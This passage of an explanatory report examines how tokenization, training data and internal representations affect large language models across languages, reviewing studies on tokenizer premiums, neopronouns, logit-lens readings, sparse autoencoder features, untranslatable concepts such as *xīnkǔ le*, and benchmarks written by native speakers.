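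Premiums can mislead because each one compares a tokenizer's handling of a language only with its own handling of English. A tokenizer that cuts English into small pieces will have a low premium for other languages without handling them any better. The current Claude tokenizer has a French premium of 1.45, lower than Llama 3's 1.58, but it cut the French news into 122,000 tokens, while Llama 3's produced about 84,000.

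The same problem probably explains Câmara's most surprising result. A Brazilian tokenizer built for Portuguese had a premium of 1.61 for Guarani, an Indigenous language of South America, while the best global tokenizer had one of 2.11. Câmara, who founded a company that develops language models, concludes that vocabularies built outside English can help other languages of the Global South. But the Brazilian tokenizer needs far more tokens for English than for Portuguese, so dividing by its English count lowers the premium for every other language. It may well use more tokens for Guarani than other tokenizers do.

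### From cost to meaning

A high premium makes a model expensive to use in a language, but the model may still understand the language well. Some tokenizers do destroy meaning, because they replace whole stretches of text in scripts they don't cover with a single "unknown" token. Câmara found that the Brazilian tokenizer does this to as much as half of the text in some non-Latin scripts. This is probably also why Churchill and Skiena found that T5, an older Google model, appeared to encode Chinese five times more efficiently than English. Tokenizers that start from bytes avoid this problem because they can encode any text.

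With those tokenizers, the worry is about how much information a fragment gives the model. A model stores only one list of numbers for "ir", whichever word the fragment came from, so it has to infer the word from nearby tokens. Models do this all the time, and a concept doesn't need its own token. "Sexual harassment", for example, is one concept even though it takes at least two tokens and its parts occur in many other phrases.

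Premiums are also a poor guide to what a model has learned. With Llama 3's tokenizer, the premium for Wolof, a language of Senegal, is 1.78, not far above the 1.58 for French, although the web contains vastly more French. Wolof uses the Latin alphabet, so the tokenizer can build its words from fragments that are common in other languages. The model may still have learned very little about what those words mean.

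Even so, splitting can affect what a model writes. In a review of controlled experiments, *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) cites a finding by Lesci and colleagues that giving a string its own token, instead of splitting it into two, can make a model assign it up to 17 times the probability. A model rarely writes strings to which it assigns low probability, so splitting could make it fail to produce a term that it would recognize if someone else used it.

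### Training models to use "xe"

*Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem with neopronouns, using four Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The tokenizer used an average of 1.20 tokens per word for the forms of "he" and "she" but 1.87 for those of nine neopronouns. It kept "xe" whole but split "xem", "xir" and "xirself".

Each test sentence stated a person's pronouns and then left a gap for one of them, for example in a sentence about a fan asking Casey for an autograph. The researchers checked which pronoun the model gave the highest probability. Depending on the model, this pronoun was correct in 73% to 97% of the sentences about people who use "he" and 56% to 76% of those about people who use "she". For "xe", no model was right more than 0.7% of the time. Choosing at random would have been more accurate, so the models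 strongly favored other pronouns even though the prompt had just given the right one.

The models hardly treated the forms of "xe" as pronouns. Ovalle and colleagues tested the models on ungrammatical versions of the sentences, with a word such as "the" or "those" in front of the pronoun. With "xe", the models ranked an ungrammatical version above the grammatical one at least 85% of the time.

The researchers then trained the smallest model further on Wikipedia biographies in which they had replaced some of the pronouns with forms of "xe". One copy kept its original tokens, which split these forms into fragments, and another received a new, whole token for each form. When 10% of the pronouns were replaced, accuracy on "xe" rose to 14.5% with fragments and 37.8% with whole tokens. Preference for the ungrammatical sentences stayed at 89% with fragments but fell to 27% with whole tokens. Both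 copies learned from the same biographies, so the difference must come from the tokens.

The paper's summary reports a larger improvement, from 14.1% to 58.4%. The higher figure is the best result and came from training on text in which half the pronouns were forms of "xe", so some of the gain comes from extra examples. Keeping neopronouns as whole tokens helped most when they made up less than 30% of the pronouns. This suggests that a model can partly make up for split words if it has enough text to learn from.

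In another version of the experiment, the researchers gave the model whole tokens but trained only the numbers stored for its tokens. Accuracy reached 53.6% with replacements at just 10%. The model had evidently already learned how English pronouns work, and training mainly had to connect the new words to what it had learned. However, accuracy on "he" fell from 97% to 85%, and the model still produced the wrong form of "xe", such as "xir" for "xem", about 60% of the time.

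This is the best evidence that splitting a word can itself do harm. The models were tiny by today's standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current chatbot gets someone's pronouns wrong. Size didn't help within the range that Ovalle and colleagues tested, though, and the largest model was right about "xe" only 0.3% of the time. The experiment also tests grammar, and a model could use "xe" perfectly and still describe non-binary people as outsiders do.

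### Test scores in 16 African languages

Testing whether splitting lowers a model's performance across a whole language is harder, because few researchers can afford to retrain a large model with different tokens. Lundin and colleagues instead looked for a correlation between splitting and accuracy. They gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages on mathematics, geography, microeconomics, international law and general facts. On average, the models scored 30 percentage points lower in these languages than in English.

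The researchers compared accuracy with fertility across the languages, separately for each subject and each of the ten models whose fertility they could calculate. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 comparisons. The link was statistically significant in 24 of them, and in 12 after a correction for running so many tests. In those 12, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 points lower for each additional token per word.

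Fertility explained up to 52% of the variation in accuracy. That figure comes from the model Aya 23 on elementary mathematics, where its average score in the African languages was 25.8%. Guessing would have given 25%, so the model showed little ability for fertility to explain. None of the 12 results that survived the correction came from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek R1.

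The link was strongest for microeconomics and weakest for general facts. This difference may reflect what people have written about in each language, since a model's training data could easily include the names of countries in Zulu but no explanation of supply and demand. If fragments simply made a language hard for models to process, they should affect every subject.

DeepSeek's R1 and V3 allow a more direct comparison because they share a base model and have essentially the same tokenizer, but DeepSeek then trained R1 to reason step by step. The two models scored nearly the same in English, but in the African languages R1 averaged 67% and V3 54%. Since both models split words in essentially the same way, the fragments can't explain all of V3's shortfall.

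Lundin and colleagues themselves warn that high fertility tends to accompany scarce training data. If a tokenizer's training text contains little Yoruba, it splits Yoruba words into many fragments, and the model's own training text probably contains little Yoruba too. Fertility and accuracy would then be correlated even if splitting did no harm.

### Translating into 204 languages

*LingBench++* (Lian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports results that seem to be evidence against blaming the tokenizer. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated ten sentences between English and each of 204 languages, counting a language twice if the test set included it in two scripts. A program scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its sequences of characters matched those in a professional translation. The average score was 64 for translations into English and 44 for translations out of it.

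The model returned nothing 73 times when translating out of English and 7 times when translating into English. Most of these failures involved languages with almost no digital data, such as Tamasheq, Nuer and Kabiyè, all spoken in Africa.

In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) found that a language's family and level of digital resources predicted how well the model translated it, but its script did not. They argue that script should have mattered if models failed mainly because tokenizers had been trained on too little of a language's written form.

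The model's greater difficulty writing Nuer than reading it is harder to interpret. Lian and colleagues take this as a sign of scarce training data. The tokenizer cuts Nuer into the same fragments in both cases, and the model could usually read it well enough to produce some English. But splitting could also make writing harder than reading, because the model has to choose each fragment correctly when it writes, and every extra fragment is another chance to make a mistake.

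The result for script is weak evidence too. Lian and colleagues ran the test once, with ten sentences per language, and call their findings preliminary. Many scripts are used by only one language in the test, which makes any effect of script hard to detect. Hsieh and Lian acknowledge that scripts also differ in how much text exists in them, so the effect of script is hard to separate from the effect of the amount of text.

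The bigger problem is that a language's script is a poor guide to how much a tokenizer splits its text. Nuer and Kabiyè use the Latin alphabet with extra letters, and the Yoruba results show that a tokenizer can break such text into very small pieces. Lian and colleagues would have learned more by comparing translation quality with each language's premium. They could also have compared the two versions of each of the eight languages that appear in two scripts in their test. Churchill and Skiena found that the premium for Tamasheq drops sharply when it is written in Latin letters instead of its traditional Tifinagh script. If Gemini translated both versions equally badly, splitting would be an unlikely cause of the poor translations.

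### Fairer tokenizers

Developers could make tokenizers more equal without waiting for communities to write more. Foroutan and colleagues propose *parity-aware* byte-pair encoding. Before each join, the program compares translations of the same sentences to find the language whose text the tokenizer compresses least. It then joins the pair that is most frequent in that language, and the new token applies to text in every language. Ordinary byte-pair encoding always joins a frequent English pair before a rarer Tamil one, but the parity-aware version gives Tamil the next join whenever its text is the least compressed.

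The researchers tried this on 30 languages and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens for the same content. The coefficient fell from 0.064 to 0.007, and the total number of tokens hardly changed. Languages with less data therefore needed fewer tokens than before.

Fairer tokenization did not noticeably improve the models' accuracy. Foroutan and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models with the ordinary tokenizer and with two compromise versions of the fairer tokenizer, then tested them in 22 languages. One compromise version did slightly better than the ordinary tokenizer in 14 languages and slightly worse in 6, but nearly all the differences were within the margin of error.

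If splitting were the main reason models do badly in some languages, more equal splitting should have helped those languages. But this experiment would probably have missed a moderate benefit, because the ordinary tokenizer was already fairly equal by this measure and the models were weak. In Bengali, the model with the ordinary tokenizer scored 25%, the score expected from guessing, and the models with more equal splitting scored about 24%. The experiment was only meant to check that more equal splitting did no harm, and the result is reassuring on that point.

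A simpler remedy is to build the tokenizer from a better mixture of text. Serval, whose company is developing a French tokenizer, tested this with English and French. Raising the share of French from zero to a quarter cut the premium for French from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising it further to three quarters saved only another 2.3% of French tokens and added 3.8% to the English ones. A modest share thus brings most of the benefit. But a vocabulary has limited room, and Serval's finished French tokenizer needs 30% more tokens than Mistral's for Spanish and 38% more for German.

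Changing an existing model's tokenizer is difficult because the model learned its stored numbers for the old tokens. When Serval simply added about 24,000 French tokens to Qwen3's tokenizer, the premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43, and using the new tokens would still require retraining part of the model.

### How much splitting explains

The other experiments that Meister reviews show that tokenization affects performance, but their results differ on which features of a tokenizer matter. When Rust and colleagues replaced multilingual tokenizers with ones made for a single language, results improved in nearly every case, and the choice of tokenizer mattered about as much as the language's share of the training data. Ali and colleagues also found that the choice of tokenizer affected performance, but neither fertility nor the premium reliably predicted which tokenizer would do better. Where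 a tokenizer splits text may matter more than how many fragments it produces. In arithmetic, for example, changing only how a tokenizer groups digits shifted accuracy by about 20%.

Evidence about data is more consistent. Across 29 languages, *M-GATE* found a correlation of 0.86 between how well models translate a language and the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl. Some of that correlation may come from splitting, since tokenizers usually keep fewer words whole in languages with a small share.

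The effects of tokenization and training data are hard to separate in Google's models. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 75 on low-resource African and South American languages, and the next best model scored 44. Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer, which Gemini 2.0 also used, has the lowest premiums for Hindi and Khmer in Serval's comparison. Better tokens may have contributed to Gemini's lead, but so may more training text in those languages.

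Splitting probably causes some of the gaps, mainly because a model needs more examples before it can use a split word reliably. That would explain why whole tokens helped most with "xe" when examples were few. For most languages, the shortage of text probably matters more, because a model can't learn much from so little text, however the tokenizer splits it. Developers could improve a model's use of "xe" by giving each form its own token and training the model briefly on suitable text, but for Nuer they would first have to find much more text.

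## Whether models force other languages into English concepts

Some critics think a model's internal processing does more damage than its tokenizer, which only affects how text enters the model. They argue that a model trained mostly on English may convert a Hindi question into English concepts, work out the answer in those, and translate it back into Hindi. If so, the model could write fluent Hindi and still reason about every *tau* (a father's elder brother) as an "uncle".

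### Reading the activations early

After its last layer, a model turns its activations into a prediction by giving every token in its vocabulary a score:

score of token t = uₜ · h

Here h is the list of activations, uₜ is a list of numbers the model stores for token t, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The model then converts the scores into probabilities. Activations have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply this step to an earlier layer and see which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. This method is called the *logit lens* because the scores are called logits.

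*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used it on Meta's Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English. In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word for the model to translate, such as *fleur* ("flower"), for which the correct answer was 花. The researchers chose Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English equivalents, so that they could read the probabilities of the Chinese and English words directly.

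The largest model has 80 layers, and the lens showed nothing recognizable in the first 40. From layer 41 to layer 70, the most probable word was usually the English "flower". The Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The pattern was similar when the model filled in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, with no translation involved.

Wendler and colleagues think Llama 2's middle layers work with abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, because the model has seen so much English. They reject the conclusion that it translates into English and back.

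The lens alone can't settle the question. It always ranks the vocabulary, even when the activations don't represent a word. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between alphabets, notes that developers don't train the intermediate layers to be read this way, so the readings can be unreliable, especially in early layers. A reading also shows only that a word can be decoded from the activations, so the intervention test is still needed.

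### Nouns in English, grammar in French

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) tested whole sentences rather than single words. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the lens's readings. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but *du* and *le* did not. Nouns and verbs generally appeared in English first more often than grammatical words did.

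The table gives the results for Mandarin, which avoid one difficulty with the European languages, where some words are spelled the same as in English.

| Model | Languages it was trained for | Mandarin words that appeared in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

Schut and colleagues suggest that small models may also rely more on English, but Aya is half the size of Llama and relied on English least.

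They then added steering vectors for topics such as animals, to see whether the models would mention the topic. Vectors calculated from English sentences worked best, even when both the prompt and the output were in another language. The researchers conclude that the models choose these words in English. A less dramatic explanation is that the models handle English best, so English examples give a cleaner vector for "animal". Either way, vectors made from English sentences changed what the models wrote in French, so the models must use much of the same machinery to choose a topic in both languages.

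### Models trained on less English

If the English detour comes from the training text, it should shrink in models trained on a smaller share of English. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 2 with BLOOM, whose training text was only 31.3% English. They asked both models factual questions in Chinese and identified the language of the ten most probable tokens at each layer. English dominated the middle and upper layers of Llama 2. The same layers of BLOOM showed a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages, mostly written in the Latin alphabet. English was therefore less dominant in BLOOM, but Chinese was still not prominent. The version of BLOOM they tested was also less than a tenth the size of Llama 2, so training text may not be the only reason for the difference.

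Both models seemed to use much the same internal space for every language. In the middle layers, a question about Canada's capital produced similar activations in English and in Arabic. The activations were less similar between a question about Canada's capital and one about Spain's, so they encoded the answer as well as the type of question.

Llama 2 sometimes represented the right answer in its middle layers but gave a wrong one, as when it was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada and answered "Toronto" instead of "Ottawa". When Wang and colleagues bypassed the computations in the final layers, the models answered more accurately and more consistently across languages. In these cases the errors came from converting the shared space into Chinese words, not from an English way of understanding capitals.

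Capitals are the same in every culture, however. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) ran a more relevant test, using questions whose answers depend on culture. When the model's internal language and the language of the answer were associated with different cultures, the middle layers first produced answers that fitted the internal language. This does no harm if later layers correct the answer, but GPT-4o's orange pumpkins in Japanese could be a case where they didn't.

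### A space that belongs to no language

Other researchers think that models are growing out of English. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, studied 20 open models, including several generations of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They switched off small parts of each model, which they call neurons, to find those that mattered for processing English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French or German. Neurons that mattered for all six languages counted as shared, and the rest as exclusive. They then measured how much worse the model became at predicting text when they removed each kind:

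importance of shared neurons = (damage from removing shared neurons ÷ their number) ÷ (damage from removing exclusive neurons ÷ their number)

Newer models tended to have a higher proportion of shared neurons, and the shared neurons mattered more. Within a series of similar-sized models, the proportion had an average correlation of 0.92 with scores on multilingual tests. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of abstract thought that isn't tied to any language.

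But a part of a model that every language uses may still favor one of them. Suppose a model had learned the concept "uncle" from English and used it for every Hindi sentence about a *tau* (a father's older brother) or a *chacha* (a father's younger brother). The neurons involved would count as shared because they matter for both languages. The study shows that newer models reuse more of the same parts across languages, but we would also expect this if they forced every language into English concepts.

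*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) tested more directly whether a concept can be separated from its language. It took activations from a prompt asking for the Italian translation of a German word and copied them into a prompt asking for the Chinese translation of a French word with a different meaning. Depending on the layer, this can change either the concept or the language of the answer without changing the other. That would be hard to explain if the model stored each concept as an English word, but the test used common words with equivalents in all these languages.

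### Results from 2026

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found that some of the English in a model's middle layers carries no content. They looked for sentences that a model translated well between one pair of languages but badly between another. For example, a model might translate the Hindi version of a sentence well into English but translate the Kashmiri version badly into Chinese. They then used activation patching, copying activations from the successful prompt into the failing one. As a control, they copied activations from a successful translation of an unrelated sentence.

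In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying activations at layer 16 made the model switch to English, and the unrelated sentence worked just as well as the matching one. The activations at that layer effectively set the output language to English. At layer 17, the matching sentence began to work better. The change was clearest on multiple-choice reading questions that the model got right in one language and wrong in another. Copying activations from the version it got right gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while activations from an unrelated question never did much better than guessing. The model chose between closely related languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, much later, at about layer 24. Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 followed the same order, though the stages were less distinct in Llama.

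So when the lens shows "flower", it may partly reflect the model's default output language. But the copied activations came from prompts that asked for English, so they show when an English signal can take over, but not that every prompt starts with one. The models were also fairly small and had not been through post-training.

The amount of English a researcher finds also depends on the method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same activations. The first was the logit lens. The second, the *tuned lens*, first adjusts each layer's activations to predict the model's final ones. The third compares the activations with those typical of each language, without translating them into words. The logit lens found the most English, and the other two usually favored the language of the task.

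None of these methods has been shown to be the correct one. Wendler and colleagues deliberately avoided the tuned lens because a method trained to predict the final Chinese word could hide a detour through English. Bayazit and colleagues accept that nobody can check the results against a known internal language. But models differed even when examined with the logit lens. In translation tasks where neither language was English, English words remained strong competitors in Llama 2, were weaker in Aya 23 and were weakest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. Post-training made little difference.

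Adapting a model to one language seems to have a similar effect. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that the lens showed English earlier in Qwen 3 than in two models adapted to Japanese. In the last few layers, one of the adapted models moved toward English and the other moved away from it. The lens couldn't separate Japanese from Chinese because the languages share many characters.

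Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so we can read directly which language they reason in. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* reports that most of the models it examined reasoned mainly in English, often even when they answered in another language. This is avoidable, since one large Qwen model reasoned entirely in the language of the question on a test of regional knowledge. Reasoning in English also doesn't have to lose meaning, because a model can write "his father's elder brother." But it may write "his uncle" instead and then have nothing more precise to translate back.

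### What can hide behind "uncle"

The same is true of activations. Suppose a model used only two numbers, one for being an uncle and one for whether he is older or younger than the father. A sentence about a *tau* might give the activations (3, 1). The model compares them with the numbers it stores for each word:

| Word | Stored numbers | Score for (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| uncle | (1, 0) | 3.0 |
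| tau | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.6 |
| chacha | (0.6, −0.8) | 1.0 |

The lens decodes the middle layer as "uncle", but the second number in that layer still encodes that he is the elder brother. If a later layer raises that number from 1 to 2, the score for *tau* rises to 3.4 and the model writes the right Hindi word.

Real models have much more room for this. The largest Llama 2 uses 8,192 numbers for each token, and Wendler and colleagues found that its middle-layer activations were only about a fifth as closely aligned with the vocabulary as an ordinary token is. Much of the unaligned part had no effect on which word the lens displayed, but later layers could still use it. The lens also displays only single tokens, so it can't show a Hindi word that the tokenizer has split. It may show an English word partly because English words are more often single tokens. Wendler and colleagues found that the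 detour through English was weaker where a language had its own whole-word tokens.

A more basic problem is the choice of words. The researchers needed words like "flower" and "water", which have close equivalents in most languages, so their tests could not show what happens to a concept that English lacks. *Translating the Untranslatable* (2026) distinguishes words for things that another culture doesn't have from words whose obvious translation leaves out a detail. Its example of the second kind is the several Chinese words for "uncle".

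Translating from Hindi to Chinese could test this, because both languages have separate words for a father's elder brother (*bófù* in Chinese) and younger brother (*shūfù*). A model whose middle layers kept only "uncle" would confuse the two. If a model regularly got them right, its middle layers must have kept the distinction, whatever English word the lens displayed.

### Features that belong to one language

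Another approach is to look for parts of a model that respond to only one language. Researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate program that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time:

activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature and each a is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features. Researchers found the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude with a tool of this kind.

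In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched about two million features of Llama 3.2 1B for ones specific to any of 15 languages. They counted a feature as specific to a language if it was active in at least 98% of the examples in that language and less than half as often in every other language. They found 540 such features, mostly in the middle and later layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers.

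Suppressing the features for one language made the model worse at predicting text in that language but had relatively little effect on its predictions in other languages. Strengthening them could make the model write in that language without any prompt. Counting which features were active identified a text's language about as well as a standard language-identification program.

So the model doesn't turn everything into English and discard information about the original language. Despite the paper's title, though, these features help the model track which language it is using, and are not concepts in the sense used in this report. The search kept only features that were active in nearly every example, so it would have excluded a feature for the Akan concept of *ntoro*, which would be active only when somebody mentioned it. Two of the English features responded to things like filler words,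 dates and conjunctions.

A search for rarer features could easily miss them. According to *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), autoencoders trained only on English represent uncommon features of other languages weakly or lose them. Even good features don't always control the output. Qian and Scherrer found features that clearly separated Norwegian from Swedish, but changing them didn't change which language Gemma wrote. For the switch to English, copying whole activations worked, but no set of features they tried did. So if researchers looked for a feature for *ntoro* and found nothing, they would have learned little about whether the model had the concept.

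### A concept as a cloud of uses

Hsieh and Lian think the problem starts with how people test models. Most multilingual tests rely on the assumption that every concept has an equivalent in every other language and can be translated there and back without loss. Hsieh and Lian argue that some concepts have no such equivalent, and that a model can look competent because the test doesn't measure what was lost.

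Their main example is the Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le*, which acknowledges someone's effort. A boss may say it to a subordinate, colleagues may say it to each other, and people may say it to someone serving them. It can also be ironic. A translator who always writes "good job" conveys the general idea but loses the differences in rank and obligation. If a test's reference translations also always use "good job", a model that does the same gets full marks.

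To make this precise, they treat a concept as the collection of its uses. A researcher gathers many sentences containing the phrase that expresses the concept, runs them through a multilingual model, and records the activations at the phrase. The activations from each sentence are one point, and the points together form a *usage cloud*. For *xīnkǔ le*, the cloud should have a separate region for each kind of use.

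A translation then becomes a map, written τ, from the cloud A of the original phrase to the cloud B of its translation. Hsieh and Lian set two conditions. The map is *lexically faithful* if it takes the center of one cloud close to the center of the other:

distance between τ(center of A) and center of B < ε

It is *structurally faithful* if points keep roughly the same neighbors, in the same order of closeness:

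average change in neighbor rank between A and τ(A) < δ

The numbers ε and δ set how much error to allow. Translating *xīnkǔ le* as "good job" may meet the first condition, because the two phrases are used similarly on average. It fails the second if a boss's thanks and a colleague's irony end up with the same representation.

A pair of expressions is *unalignable* if no map meets both conditions:

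smallest possible value, over all maps τ, of max(lexical error ÷ ε, structural error ÷ δ) > 1

Hsieh and Lian describe several ways this can happen. One language may require a distinction that the other doesn't make, as with honorifics or verb forms that show how the speaker knows something. A word's meaning may also have changed over time. Mandarin *qíng* now means feeling or affection, but in classical texts it mainly meant the facts of a situation, so no single English word fits both periods. Or the two languages may divide up a whole area of meaning differently.

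The framework describes a real weakness in translation tests. It also fits the view that models have an outsider's version of a concept, which gets the general idea right but misses the distinctions that matter to insiders. It is less successful as a proof that some concepts can't be translated.

The definition has to require τ to map each Mandarin point to an actual English use. If τ could be any map, a researcher could shift all the Mandarin points together until their center matched the English center. Every point would keep its neighbors, both errors would be zero, and nothing would be unalignable. But with this requirement, the result depends on which English sentences the researcher happened to collect.

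The definition also compares only one pair of expressions, but English speakers can use different ones in different situations. They can thank a courier for coming out in the rain, tell a colleague she must be exhausted, or say "well done" sarcastically. "Good job" may be unalignable with *xīnkǔ le* even though English can express each use of *xīnkǔ le*, much as it can describe a *tau*. The mismatch would then be a lexical gap, and a model could still have the concept.

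The clouds also depend on the encoder, the model that produces them. An encoder that had learned little Mandarin might place every use of *xīnkǔ le* in the same spot, while a better one would separate them. Hsieh and Lian accept that two encoders may give different results and regard this as an advantage, since they want to diagnose particular models. But a measure that depends on the encoder can't show that a concept resists translation in principle, which is what they set out to argue. They also report no measurements of a real cloud for *xīnkǔ le*, and their illustration of a failed alignment uses invented points.

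### Nine models and Yami

Their own experiment concerns Yami, also called Tao, an endangered language of Orchid Island in Taiwan, where the Tao people number about 5,000. It tests whether something visible in a model's activations is also something researchers can use. Hsieh and Lian call the difference the *representation–intervention gap*:

gap = how well researchers can read a structure from the activations − how much intervening on it changes the output

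Both quantities range from 0 to 1, so a large gap between them means that the structure is easy to see but intervening on it has little effect.

For the first part, they recorded how often each neuron in nine models was active for each language and compared the patterns. In all nine, the three languages most similar to Yami were relatives of it, such as Filipino, Cebuano and Malagasy. But when they added more languages with little text, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, African languages unrelated to Yami, were about as close to it as some of its relatives. Across 16 languages, distance from Yami had a correlation of 0.88 with the logarithm of the amount of text available. The models may mostly have been grouping together languages they had learned poorly, rather than languages from the same family.

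For the second part, they trained the models to translate between Yami and Chinese using about 24,500 pairs of words and sentences. They used a standard method to find the neurons most specific to Yami, at most 1% of those in the layers concerned. In one version of the training, only those neurons could change in these layers. In another, only an equal number of randomly chosen neurons could change, and in a third, all of them could. The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

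Training only the Yami neurons gave translation scores an average of 0.29 points higher than training randomly chosen neurons, with a plausible range from 0.82 points worse to 1.24 better. Unrestricted training scored 3.75 points higher on average than training only the Yami neurons, and did better in all nine models. Even if the activations contained information about Yami, using them to choose neurons didn't produce better translations.

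Hsieh and Lian caution that a different intervention might have worked. Every version of the training also allowed changes to the model's attention layers, which may have accounted for most of what the model learned and hidden any benefit from choosing the right neurons. The selection method may also simply find neurons that identify text as Yami, as Andrylie and colleagues' features seem to do for larger languages, and training those neurons wouldn't necessarily help a model translate.

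The study also has little to do with unalignable concepts. It measured translation across a whole language, using entries of which about half were only one or two words long, and never compared culturally loaded terms with ordinary ones. A model could fail this way even if every Yami word had an exact Chinese equivalent. The other evidence they cite has similar problems. Besides the translation test in 204 languages, they mention puzzles from a linguistics olympiad, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.55 for Indo-European languages and 0.29 for Papuan ones. They read this as a possible sign that models struggle with languages whose structure differs from that of languages the models know. But Gemini's best score, 0.70, was for language isolates, which have no known relatives.

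Hsieh and Lian grant that their evidence doesn't rule out the simplest reply, that more data would fix the problem, although they suspect that data alone won't. One of their predictions could help test this. English and Mandarin both have plenty of text, including informal text, so if scarcity were the whole explanation, models should handle casual Mandarin about as well as formal Mandarin. Hsieh and Lian expect models to do worse on casual speech, where phrases like *xīnkǔ le* depend most on who is talking to whom. They propose asking native speakers to choose the most fitting continuation of a conversation, then subtracting how often the speakers disagree among themselves from how often a model disagrees with the most popular choice. That would test whether a model knows when a boss would say *xīnkǔ le* and what it would mean from a colleague, without anyone having to find an English word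 for it.

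## Whether wrong answers show missing knowledge

Suppose someone asks a model in Telugu, a language of southern India, about a local wedding custom, and the model picks the wrong answer from a list. It may never have learned the custom, or it may know the custom but have misread the Telugu. The question may also be faulty, perhaps because a translator chose the wrong word or because families differ and two of the answers are right. The model loses the same mark in each case, so a low score alone doesn't show that the model lacks a community's concepts.

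To find out what went wrong, researchers can change one thing at a time. They can ask the question again in English, ask something in Telugu that requires no local knowledge, or ask native speakers whether the question makes sense.

### What translated benchmarks measure

Most multilingual benchmarks are translations of English ones. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and Global-MMLU extends it to 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, reports that Claude Fable 5.2's score in Yoruba is 98.5% of its score in English. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the figure is 87.0%. An October 2025 version of the page, which used a different translation of MMLU, gave figures between 46.1% and 78.9% for the five Claude models it listed.

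Evidently, the best models can now read Yoruba well and reason about what they read. But the questions come from English-language exams, including some on American law and history. A model could get nearly all of them right while knowing very little about how Yoruba people live.

Translation can also break a question. For *Global PIQA* (2025), a benchmark of everyday common sense, researchers wrote English questions meant to be free of local culture, and native speakers corrected machine translations into 131 language varieties. One question depended on the difference between melting sugar and dissolving it, but at least 25 of the languages use the same verb for both, so the team dropped it from every language. Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, has no words for north, south, east or west, which ruled out two more questions in that language. Urhobo, also from Nigeria, has words for only three colors,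 so its translator had to adapt foreign words for blue and yellow. Without these checks, models would have lost marks in Ekpeye on questions that made no sense to its speakers.

Scoring can be unreliable even when the question is sound. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Worlds*, collected nearly 8,000 Chinese sentences that contain idioms, slang or terms tied to Chinese life. They asked people whether translations conveyed those expressions correctly, and compared these judgments with automatic scores. BLEU, the measure Hsieh and Lian used for Yami, had a correlation of only 0.30 with the human judgments. COMET, a newer measure, reached 0.45. In one case, people rejected a clumsy translation of an idiom about someone who yields to coaxing but not to force, and accepted a translation that correctly identified a case of nepotism. Both measures scored the rejected translation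 higher.

### Questions written by native speakers

The other half of *Global PIQA* avoids translation. More than 350 researchers, most of them working on languages they speak, wrote questions directly in 136 language varieties. One group spent a month adapting things that family and friends had said, and another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents. About 60% of the questions concern local food, customs, sayings and the like. A few groups had language models draft questions but threw most of the drafts away. The two groups that kept count used 14.6% and 22.0% of them.

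The researchers tested models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of these closed models averaged over 90% across all the languages, and the best open model, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 84.9%. The averages hide some very low scores, though, and the low scores are worse than they look. Each question written by native speakers has only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The translated questions have four, so guessing would score 25%. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, we can estimate how many answers it knew:

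share known = (score − score from guessing) ÷ (100% − score from guessing)

The table applies this to the best score that any model achieved in six of the weakest languages.

| Language | Translated questions | Share known | Native questions | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 92% | 89% | 72% | 44% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 93% | 76% | 52% |
| Isoko | 60% | 47% | 96% | 92% |
| Ekpeye | 33% | 11% | 65% | 30% |
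| Meitei | not tested | | 63% | 26% |
| Burushaski | not tested | | 59% | 18% |

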